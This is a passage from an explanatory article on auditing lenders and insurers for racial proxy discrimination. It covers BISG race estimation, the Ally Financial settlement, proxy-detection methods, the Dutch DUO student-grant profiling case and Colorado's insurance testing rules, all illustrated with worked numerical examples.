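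About 10% of Americans have surnames that aren't in the census table. The CFPB left these people out, which removed about 12% of its original mortgage sample. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) instead trains a model on the listed names and uses it to predict the racial breakdown of unlisted ones. Other countries may not have such a table, and *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes a version of BISG that needs only lists of names associated with each group.

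### From estimates to a measured gap

The simplest way for an auditor to use the probabilities is to label each person with their most likely race. Another is to use them as weights, so that someone with a 90% probability of being Black counts as 0.9 of a Black applicant and 0.1 of a white one. A third is to fit a regression line relating refusals to the probability of being Black, and take the difference between the predicted refusal rates at 0% and 100%.

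The choice of method greatly affects the measured gap in refusal rates. Suppose all 600 people with the example surname apply to each of two lenders. The first refuses everyone in neighbourhoods 1 and 2. The second ignores neighbourhoods but discriminates directly, refusing 50% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, that each method would give.

| Lender | True gap | Labels | Weights | Regression |
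|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses by neighbourhood | 65 | 100 | 65 | 142 |
| Refuses by race | 30 | 20 | 14 | 30 |

No method is right for both lenders. Labels exaggerate the first lender's gap because everyone labelled Black lives in a neighbourhood it refuses and everyone labelled white lives in one it accepts, so the 45 Black applicants it accepts all count as white. The regression gives an impossible answer for the same lender because it attributes the whole difference between neighbourhoods to race. Weights work for the first lender but miss more than half of the second lender's gap, because they give Black and white neighbours with the same surname identical probabilities, which hides the lender's different treatment of them.

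Chen and colleagues proved that, in a large enough sample, weights measure the racial gap correctly if people with the same name and address fare equally well whatever their race. Weights understate the gap if white applicants do better than Black applicants with the same name and address. Labels can overstate or understate it, depending on how certain the auditor has to be before assigning one.

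They then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data omit surnames, so they estimated race from the census tract alone. Using labels overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using weights understated them. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group was concentrated, and those were the applicants the labels identified correctly.

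Raising the certainty threshold from 50% to 90% made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. But Chen and colleagues don't recommend a low threshold, because its smaller error came from two larger errors that happened to offset each other.

A threshold also distorts the number of people counted in each group. When the CFPB counted applicants as Hispanic only if their estimated probability of being Hispanic was at least 80%, it found 8,314, although 11,073 had said they were Hispanic. The bureau therefore used the probabilities themselves in its investigations.

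### The range of gaps the data allow

Another approach is to report every racial gap in loan decisions that fits the data. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that names and addresses usually can't determine a single figure for the gap, because race and loan decisions are in separate datasets.

In neighbourhood 1, for example, the second lender refuses 94 of the 200 applicants. Only 20 of the 200 are white, so between 74 and 94 of the people refused must be Black. Repeating this calculation for every neighbourhood gives an overall refusal rate for Black applicants of between 26.5% and 61.5%. The white refusal rate would be 43.5% if the Black rate were at its lowest and 8.5% if it were at its highest. Without further assumptions, an auditor could say only that the gap was somewhere between 17 points in favour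 of Black applicants and 53 points against them.

The first lender refuses either everyone in a neighbourhood or nobody, so the auditor knows what happened to each group and the range shrinks to a single figure, 65 points. In general, the range is narrow when the available information almost determines either a person's race or the lender's decision.

Kallus and colleagues calculated such ranges for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as clues to race. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. With income as the only clue, the researchers could narrow the range by assuming that, within each race, people with similar incomes have similar approval rates. The narrower range suggested that white applicants had a higher approval rate than Black applicants or about the same rate.

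Surnames and smaller areas would probably narrow the ranges further, so this test is harsher than a test of BISG would be. Strong clues to race can show whether a disparity exists. In a second test, on dosing recommendations for the blood thinner warfarin, Kallus and colleagues used patients' genes as clues to race. The results clearly showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, an algorithm was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others.

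### Estimated race in a regression

Auditors often need to account for legitimate differences between people, such as age, before comparing racial groups. They usually do this with a regression that includes race as a variable. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* tests what happens when estimated race replaces actual race in these regressions.

The study used records of 1.85 million North Carolina voters who reported their race when they registered. It matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for people of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code, based on a standard driver with a clean record and a 2017 Honda Accord. It then labelled each voter with their most likely race according to BIFSG.

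About 74% of the people labelled Black were Black, a figure the paper reports as the method's accuracy for this group. But of the voters who said they were Black, the method labelled only 65% as Black and 32% as white. The regressions then gave these differences between Black and white voters' premiums:

| Adjusted for | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and gender | $2.55 | $3.26 |
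| Age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

Two errors worked in opposite directions. Mislabelling mixes the groups, so each group's average moves towards the other's. If the mistakes had been unrelated to premiums except through race, this would have reduced the first gap from $2.66 to $1.71. But BIFSG tends to label people as Black if they live in ZIP codes with many Black residents, and those ZIP codes also had higher premiums. This second error widened the gap by more than the first narrowed it. The net effect was different for other groups. Before any adjustment, the gap between Hispanic and white voters fell from $3.55 to $3.32.

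The premiums depended only on ZIP code, age and gender, so this test resembles the case of the lender that refuses applicants by neighbourhood, where labels also exaggerate the gap. Weights would probably have done better than labels. The study can't show how labels perform when a firm treats neighbours of different races differently, because its premiums are averages rather than individual quotes.

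### Correcting the estimate

One way to separate race from place is to compare people with different surnames in the same area. If applicants with one surname are 65% Black and a lender refuses 39.5% of them, while applicants with another are 15% Black and it refuses 24.5% of them, the Black share differs by 50 points and the refusal rate by 15. The gap between Black and white applicants in that area is therefore 15 / 0.5 = 30 points, which is the second lender's true gap.

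A method called BIRDiE uses this idea. McCartan, Fisher and their co-authors tested it on racial differences in party registration in North Carolina, where it reduced the error by up to 84%. The method assumes that among people of the same race in the same area, surnames are unrelated to the outcome. That would be false if a loan officer reacted to the name itself. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* also predicts that the error from married names will persist under this method.

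### The Ally Financial case

The best-known use of BISG in law enforcement was against Ally Financial, one of the largest American car lenders. Ally bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It set a minimum interest rate for each borrower based on risk, then let the dealer charge up to 2.5 percentage points more and paid the dealer out of the extra interest. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2013) said this policy had led to higher charges for minority borrowers. Ally bought more than 800,000 loans during the period that the bureau and the Justice Department analysed, and the borrower's race was not recorded for any of them.

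| Group | Extra dealer markup compared with white borrowers | Borrowers affected | Average extra interest over the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 0.29 points | about 100,000 | over $300 |
| Hispanic | 0.20 points | about 125,000 | over $200 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.22 points | about 10,000 | over $200 |

Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and an $18 million penalty in what the CFPB called the federal government's largest settlement over discrimination in car loans. Ally neither admitted nor denied the findings in the order, but in a statement reported by American Banker it denied the allegations.

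The estimates soon became the subject of a political dispute. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy* (2015), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee that the committee didn't formally adopt, quoted internal CFPB documents and called the method junk science. It said the bureau knew that BISG could identify only about 19 of every 100 African Americans in a set of applicants whose race was known. It also cited a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates for a lenders' trade association, in which BISG put the Black share of applicants at 11% when it was 7.8%, an overcount of 41%.

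The first figure is less serious than it sounds, because the agencies used probabilities in their models and could estimate an average gap without identifying individual Black borrowers. They did have to identify them to decide whom to pay. In January 2016 the committee's chairman, Jeb Hensarling, called for the payments to stop until someone had verified the recipients' eligibility, according to Goodwin's *House Republicans Level Another Blow at CFPB’s Auto-Lending Policies* (2016).

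The overcount is a more serious problem for the number of victims than for the size of the gap. If the same error applied to Ally's loans, the 100,000 African American borrowers would have been about 71,000. According to the staff report, an overcount is likely because BISG uses figures for the whole population, but 19% of Black households own no vehicle, compared with 6.8% of white households.

The best reason to doubt the size of the gap comes from a draft CFPB memo from April 2013, quoted in a footnote, which said the bureau's method assumed dealers charged people differently because of their race. The agencies used BISG probabilities directly in their models, apparently in a regression like the one in the table of two lenders. Such a regression is accurate if dealers charge Black customers more than white customers from the same area. If dealers in mostly Black areas instead charged everyone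 more, the regression would exaggerate the racial gap, though Black borrowers would still have paid more on average.

Ally had also suggested other factors that might explain the markups. The agencies left them out, saying Ally hadn't provided adequate evidence that they reflected legitimate business needs. The Republican staff said the bureau knew that factors other than discrimination were causing the gaps. The order doesn't list the factors Ally proposed, so outsiders can't judge from it how much those factors would have mattered.

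Borrowers eventually received the full $80 million plus interest, according to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*. In 2018 Congress and the president cancelled the bureau's guidance on car lending, but not the credit law behind it. The case against Ally was based on the effects of its policy, not on intent to discriminate, so the bureau would have no basis for bringing it under the credit rule that took effect in July 2026.

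### Other ways to get the data

Asking people is the most direct alternative, and it is how mortgage lenders get their data. But some people won't answer, and their reasons may be related to the outcome. Say a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black ones, then surveys them afterwards. If 30% of rejected Black applicants respond and 60% of everyone else does, the approval rate among Black respondents will be 67%, and the gap will appear to be 3 points instead of 20. A lender can reduce this problem by asking before it decides, although applicants may then worry about how it will use the answer.

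Linking a firm's records to official ones, as the Federal Reserve did for its 2007 study of credit scores, avoids the need to ask people their race. A firm usually can't do this alone, because it has no right to see the official records. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* points to British government work on trusted third parties, which could link the data securely and report the results without telling an insurer anyone's race. Some people's records won't match, and linking is impossible in a country that has never recorded race.

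The third option is to compare areas without estimating anyone's race, as Britain's Financial Conduct Authority did for car insurance. This suits a rule that treats everyone in a postcode alike, but it works less well when staff or dealers can treat neighbours differently. If a lender refused 42.5% of applicants in neighbourhood 1 and 21% in neighbourhood 4, an area-level study could not show whether the lender had discriminated by race within each neighbourhood or had refused more people of every race in neighbourhood 1.

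A regulator should usually prefer a secure link to reliable records on race when it can arrange one, because the link allows it to measure the gap directly. BISG is more practical for a lender's routine checks. A lender that also offers mortgages could first test BISG on its mortgage applications, which include names, addresses and, in most cases, reported race. If BISG missed half the gap in mortgage approvals, the lender would have good reason to doubt a BISG estimate that showed only a small gap in its car loans.

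## Testing models and segments for proxy effects

An auditor who knows or has estimated people's race can measure a racial gap fairly easily. Showing that a proxy caused the gap is harder, and how much an auditor can show depends on what the firm reveals. A regulator may be able to inspect the model, while a journalist may have only the quotes on a website.

### Auditing outcomes alone

The adverse impact ratio is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by the comparison group's rate. In the four-neighbourhood city, the bank that refuses neighbourhoods 1 and 2 approves 15% of Black residents and 80% of white residents, so its ratio is 15/80, or 0.19. American auditors often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning. This four-fifths rule comes from a hiring guideline that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978.

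The ratio of two groups' approval rates can mislead when approval is very common or very rare. A lender that approves 90% of Black applicants and 95% of white ones scores 0.95, although it refuses Black applicants twice as often. A lender that approves 2% and 3% scores 0.67, although the gap is only one percentage point. Reporting both approval rates alongside the ratio is safer.

Similar approval rates across racial groups don't rule out a proxy. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that hides its use of ZIP codes by offering loans to people who don't want them. Suppose one ZIP code has 1,000 Black residents, another has 1,000 white residents, and half of each group wants a loan. The bank approves the white residents who want a loan and the Black residents who don't. It approves 50% of each group, so the ratio of approval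 rates is 1, but no Black resident who wants a loan can get one.

Adjusting scores to equalise the results can also hide a problem. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) imagine a police force that lowers some Black residents' risk scores until the racial averages match. The force still uses the original model's scores for everyone else. They note that the Supreme Court doesn't accept equal outcomes as a complete defence to a disparate impact claim.

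### Choosing the controls

Auditors often use a regression to compare people who are alike in ways that may legitimately affect the decision. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, give the standard that such a comparison tests, called conditional statistical parity:

E[prediction | legitimate features, group] = E[prediction | legitimate features]

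In words, people with the same legitimate features should get the same prediction on average, whatever group they belong to.

The result depends on which features the auditor accepts as legitimate. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with low savings, who make up 70% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. The gap is 50 points, and it vanishes when the auditor controls for savings in a regression. The bank that refuses applicants from neighbourhoods 1 and 2 has a gap of 65 points, which vanishes when the auditor controls for neighbourhood, because the bank treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike. Savings arguably explain the first lender's gap, but at the second the auditor should be testing whether neighbourhood is a proxy for race.

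Controlling for the firm's own risk score can hide a proxy effect. The Financial Conduct Authority's adjustment for insurers' claims forecasts may have done so.

The law settles some of these choices. According to Sargeant and Magnusson, British guidance lets financial firms use age to price risk. Insurers could also use sex until the EU's Court of Justice ended this, and they then had to look for unprotected information more directly related to the risk. Where the law is unclear, an auditor can run the regression with and without the disputed control and publish both results.

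### Testing how a model uses its inputs

An auditor with access to a model can check whether its inputs predict race by training a second model to guess race from them. But Datta and colleagues point out that with enough inputs almost any protected attribute becomes predictable, so most machine-learned models would fail. The test shows only that a model could infer race. If a bank approves applicants from just two ZIP codes, one mostly Black and one mostly white, the ZIP code predicts race, but the bank's rule doesn't use that information.

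They therefore look for a step inside the model that meets two conditions:

- **Association:** The result of the step is closely related to race.
- **Influence:** Changing the result of the step often changes the decision.

They measure association as

1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where X is the result of the step, Z is race, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. The score is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each can be worked out from the other. To measure influence, they replace one person's result at that step with another random person's and record how often the decision changes.

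| Lender | Association between ZIP code or neighbourhood check and race | Influence of the check | Association between final decision and race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers loans to Black residents who don't want them | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refuses neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The test flags the first lender, which would have passed an audit of approval rates. The second lender's result shows how hard it is to set a threshold. Its rule produces the largest racial gap possible from any choice of neighbourhoods in the city, yet an auditor who flagged only associations of 0.2 or more would miss it.

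The test also doesn't show why a step is useful. In the Riverside example, the ZIP code has the same association and influence whether it predicts default because of race or because a factory closed. Datta and colleagues leave it to a person to decide whether each use is acceptable. An auditor would have to add race to the model to separate the two cases.

To use the method, an auditor needs the model's code, data that include race, and a firm that isn't trying to evade the test. Because the method examines the steps in the code, two programs that always make the same decisions can get different results. This is hard to avoid, since Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based only on a model's inputs and outputs can meet four basic requirements at once. One of these is that replacing race with a perfect stand-in must still count as using a proxy.

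### Proxies made of many weak inputs

The original method can miss a proxy spread over many separate steps. Yeom and colleagues addressed this for linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. They allow the auditor to take any fraction, from none to all, of each input's contribution:

component = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with each α between 0 and 1

Here the Xs are the inputs and the βs are the model's weights. A component's association is its squared correlation with race, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions. An optimisation program searches for the most influential component whose association exceeds a chosen threshold.

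Combining inputs matters because weak associations with race add up. Suppose ten inputs on the same scale each have an association of 0.2 with race and are unrelated to one another within each racial group. Their average has an association of 0.71 with race. A review that tested each input separately, as Upstart's monitor did, could miss a proxy like this.

Yeom and colleagues built a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities and found that a combination of 58 of its 90 inputs acted as a proxy for race. The combination had an association of at least 0.85 with a community's racial make-up, compared with 0.73 for the strongest single input, and an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions. Deleting or excusing any one input made little difference, because related inputs could replace it.

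They found much weaker proxies in their approximation of the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, which scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting. No component with an association of 0.05 or more had an influence above 0.01. Their approximation explained about 80% of the variation in the real scores, so the real model could contain proxies they missed.

Their method also lets an auditor exempt an input whose use seems justified. When they exempted gang membership in the Chicago model, no remaining component had an association with race above 0.033. But if the police were more likely to list Black residents as gang members on the same evidence, the exemption would leave a biased input unflagged. As with a control in a regression, someone has to check the exempted input separately.

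### Measuring proxy discrimination in prices

A racial gap in prices and a proxy effect call for different measures. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, define one for each. Demographic unfairness is the share of the variation in prices that differences between the groups' average prices account for:

UF = Var(average price for the person's group) / Var(price)

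Their measure of proxy discrimination compares the actual prices with the closest set of prices that doesn't infer anyone's race:

PD = min E[(price − c − Σ v(d) μ(x, d))²] / Var(price)

Here μ(x, d) is the expected loss for someone with characteristics x in racial group d. The constant c and the weights v(d) must be the same for everyone, and the weights can't be negative or add up to more than 1. These conditions allow the insurer to average race out of its prices or to charge all customers the same price.

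In the Eastgate and Westgate example, borrowers of the same race cost $20 more in Eastgate. The measures give these results for three ways of setting prices:

| Pricing rule | Eastgate | Westgate | UF | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore race | $160 | $110 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Average race out | $145 | $125 | 0.36 | 0 |
| One price for everyone | $135 | $135 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging removes the proxy discrimination and cuts the racial gap from $30 to $12, but UF stays the same because the group difference and the overall variation shrink by the same proportion. An auditor who reported only UF would miss the improvement.

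A high PD shows that prices differ from the permitted set, but the auditor still has to find out why. PD would also be 0.36 if race had no effect on losses and the lender overcharged Eastgate, with prices $50 apart and costs only $20 apart.

An auditor can apply the measure to any set of prices without knowing the firm's formula, but needs enough claims data to estimate losses by race. Lindholm and colleagues also show how to divide the score among the inputs. In a real car insurance dataset, they found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group, particularly its younger drivers, and identified the variables mainly responsible.

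An insurer may have to deal with several protected attributes at once. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) compares ways of making prices insensitive to two of them. Prices made insensitive to only one attribute still had some overall sensitivity, and so did a compromise between the two sets of prices. Only prices made insensitive to both attributes had no overall sensitivity.

### Searching for badly treated clusters

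An auditor who has no data on race can use an algorithm to look for groups that a model treats unusually. The algorithm starts with everyone in one cluster and splits it in two. It then repeatedly splits whichever cluster has the most varied outcomes, such as errors or high-risk ratings, until another split would make the clusters too small. Finally, the auditor examines who is in the worst-treated cluster.

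A search like this will always find some cluster that looks badly treated, if only by chance. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) therefore built the clusters from 80% of their data and tested the differences on the other 20%. They also used a stricter standard of proof to account for the number of clusters they compared.

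They tried the method on DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency. From 2012 to 2023, DUO checked whether students who received a grant for living away from their parents really did so. It gave each student a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age, and the distance between the student's and parents' postcodes. Vocational students, younger students and those registered near their parents scored higher.

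| Cluster, 2014 | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

Cluster 3 contained more vocational students and more people who lived near their parents. The search found it without using migration background, which the researchers added only afterwards.

This demonstration is useful, but it was easy to produce. The researchers built the clusters from the same three facts that determined the risk scores, so the clusters were bound to differ in risk. A perfectly justified rule would have produced similar differences. The last column made the result troubling, and that column required national data on migration background.

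### What DUO's linked records revealed

Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit that several of those researchers work for, had already examined DUO with such data. For Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), Statistics Netherlands looked up the origins of more than 300,000 students. The agency released figures only for groups, rounded to the nearest ten, so the auditors never saw any student's background. In an earlier investigation, the consultancy PwC had used migration statistics for whole postcodes and couldn't determine whether DUO had treated similar cases alike.

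The linked records showed that distance was a strong proxy. In 2014, about 42% of the grant recipients who lived within a kilometre of their parents, but not at the same postcode, had a non-European migration background, compared with 11% of those who lived at least 50 kilometres away. Education was another strong proxy, with shares of 63% at the lowest vocational level and 13% at university. Age partly offset these two effects, because students with this background tended to be older and DUO gave older students lower scores.

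Algorithm Audit then compared students with a non-European background with students of Dutch origin at each stage:

| Stage, 2014 | Likelihood compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| Rated high risk by the profile | 2.0 times |
| Selected by staff for a check | 6.2 times |
| Received a home visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Much of the disparity arose after the algorithm had rated students' risk. Among students rated high risk, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background. Algorithm Audit found no sign of prejudice by individual officials and suggested that DUO's instructions may have contributed, for example by excluding student residences from visits. A cluster search based on the three inputs could not have found the disparity in staff selection, because it can't distinguish students whose inputs are the same.

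In 2019, students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely to be rated high risk, probably because DUO didn't know where many migrants' parents lived and put those students in a separate "unknown" category. Staff still selected students with a non-European background 3.6 times as often, so an audit of the risk ratings alone would have missed this large disparity.

The figures don't show whether misuse was equally common in both groups. The last two rows of the table suggest that, once selected, students with a non-European background were about half as likely to have a visit that found nothing. But Algorithm Audit couldn't check the visits for bias, and DUO's random samples were too small to measure misuse independently.

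The Dutch government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. In June 2026 a state commission recommended that public bodies stop all data-driven profiling, including by postcode, according to *State Commission*, a report by Cursor, a Dutch university's news site.

### Changing only the address

An outside auditor can request quotes for one imaginary customer at many addresses. Because only the address changes, any consistent difference in the quotes must come from the address. The auditor should request each quote more than once, since some firms vary prices at random.

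Census data can turn such quotes into a racial gap without anyone's race being known. Suppose an insurer in the four-neighbourhood city gives the same driver these quotes:

| Neighbourhood | Quote | Expected claims cost | Share of Black residents | Share of white residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | $860 | 60% | 6.7% |
| 2 | $800 | $780 | 25% | 13.3% |
| 3 | $700 | $700 | 10% | 36.7% |
| 4 | $650 | $660 | 5% | 43.3% |

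Weighting each neighbourhood's quote by the share of each group that lives there gives an average quote of $842.50 for Black residents and $705 for white residents, a gap of $137.50. The same calculation for expected costs gives a gap of $110, so expected costs don't explain the remaining $27.50 of the price gap.

The $110 could still contain a proxy effect, because the expected costs are the insurer's own estimates. The test also changes only the address, so it can't detect a proxy such as a customer's college or shopping habits, and it would have missed Erie Insurance's incentives to agents.

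### Redrawing the boundaries

Every comparison between areas depends on where their boundaries are drawn, which geographers call the modifiable areal unit problem. *Position: Spatial Fairness* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between a scale effect, which comes from using larger or smaller areas, and a zonal effect, which comes from grouping the same places differently.

Suppose four blocks form a square and each has 100 loan applicants:

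| | West side | East side |
|---|---|---|
| North | 90 Black applicants, 30% refused | 10 Black applicants, 10% refused |
| South | 90 Black applicants, 30% refused | 10 Black applicants, 10% refused |

If the auditor divides the square into western and eastern areas, the refusal rate is 20 points higher in the mostly Black area. If the auditor instead divides it into north and south, each area is 50% Black and has a refusal rate of 20%. The racial gap disappears from the results even though the lender's decisions haven't changed.

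If the lender treats everyone in a block alike, the true gap between Black and white applicants is 16 points, but neither division gives that figure. An auditor should therefore start with the smallest areas for which reliable data exist, then repeat the analysis with other boundaries, including those the firm uses, because a finding that depends on one map is weak evidence.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

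A less discriminatory alternative is a model that serves the same business purpose about as well with a smaller gap between groups. To look for one, a firm can train many models with different inputs or weights, discard those that predict too poorly, and compare the racial gaps of the rest. The search doesn't require anyone to prove that an input is a proxy.

Adjusting a model reduces proxy effects more in some cases than in others. When the Federal Reserve reweighted its credit-scoring model, it removed most of a distortion affecting younger people but hardly changed Black people's scores. There is also no agreed numerical threshold for when an alternative model performs "about as well" as the original, so a firm and its auditor can disagree about whether an alternative is good enough, as Upstart and its monitor did.

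There is also a mathematical limit. Suppose two groups of equal size apply for loans, and 20% of one group and 10% of the other would default. A model that predicted every default correctly would have a ten-point gap in refusals. In general, a model that is wrong about a share e of applicants must have a gap of at least

difference in default rates − 2e

If a model makes errors for 2% of applicants, the gap can't be smaller than six points, but at 5% or more, the formula allows a gap of zero. Real credit models make many mistakes, so this limit alone rarely proves that a firm couldn't reduce the gap.

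Thirty optional inputs can be combined in more than a billion ways, so failing to find a better model doesn't prove that none exists. A search can also appear to succeed by chance. If 100 models all have a true gap of ten points and each measurement has a typical random error of one point, the smallest measured gap will be about 7.5 points. The firm therefore has to measure the chosen model again on data it didn't use in the search.

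### Colorado's testing rules

Colorado has tried to require insurers to do this kind of testing. A 2021 state law forbids them from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected attributes. Rules for overseeing and documenting such systems have applied to life insurers since November 2023, and to car and health insurers since October 2025.

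Colorado has moved more slowly on its rule for statistical testing. A September 2023 draft would have required life insurers to estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums across racial groups. Insurers would have had to test individual variables if they found a statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates. Colorado had not adopted the draft when it extended the oversight rules in October 2025.

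The five-point threshold would be stricter than the four-fifths rule for a firm that approves most people. An insurer that approved 90% of one group and 95% of another would have to investigate further, even though its adverse impact ratio would be 0.95.

### An audit of a segmentation product

Suppose a lender buys the two segments from the six-neighbourhood city, "Renters" and "Owners", and refuses everyone in "Renters". An auditor could proceed as follows:

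1. **Confirm the rule.** Submit identical applications from addresses in both segments. If the lender accepts some from "Renters", it is using other information that the audit must cover.
2. **Measure the gap.** The lender approves 25% of Black residents and 62.5% of white residents. The adverse impact ratio is 0.40 and the gap is 37.5 points. Census figures are enough here because the lender treats everyone in a neighbourhood alike.
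3. **Test for a proxy.** Compare past default rates within each race. "Renters" defaulted more often than "Owners" by 6 points among Black borrowers, 6.8 among white borrowers and 6 overall. The segment predicts default just as well within each group, so its usefulness doesn't come from tracking race. The rule has a disparate impact but doesn't meet the definition of proxy discrimination used here.
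4. **Move the boundary.** If neighbourhood C joins "Owners", the gap widens to about 44 points, yet the adverse impact ratio improves from 0.40 to 0.46. The auditor should report both figures and explain that a small change to the segments affects them.
5. **Look for an alternative.** Suppose a model based on applicants' own savings and repayment records also refuses half of all applicants, but approves 40% of Black applicants and 55% of white ones. The gap falls to 15 points. If the model predicts default at least as well on new data, the lender has little business reason to keep using the segments.
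6. **Check again after each update.** New census data or a new clustering can move whole neighbourhoods between segments, even if their names stay the same.
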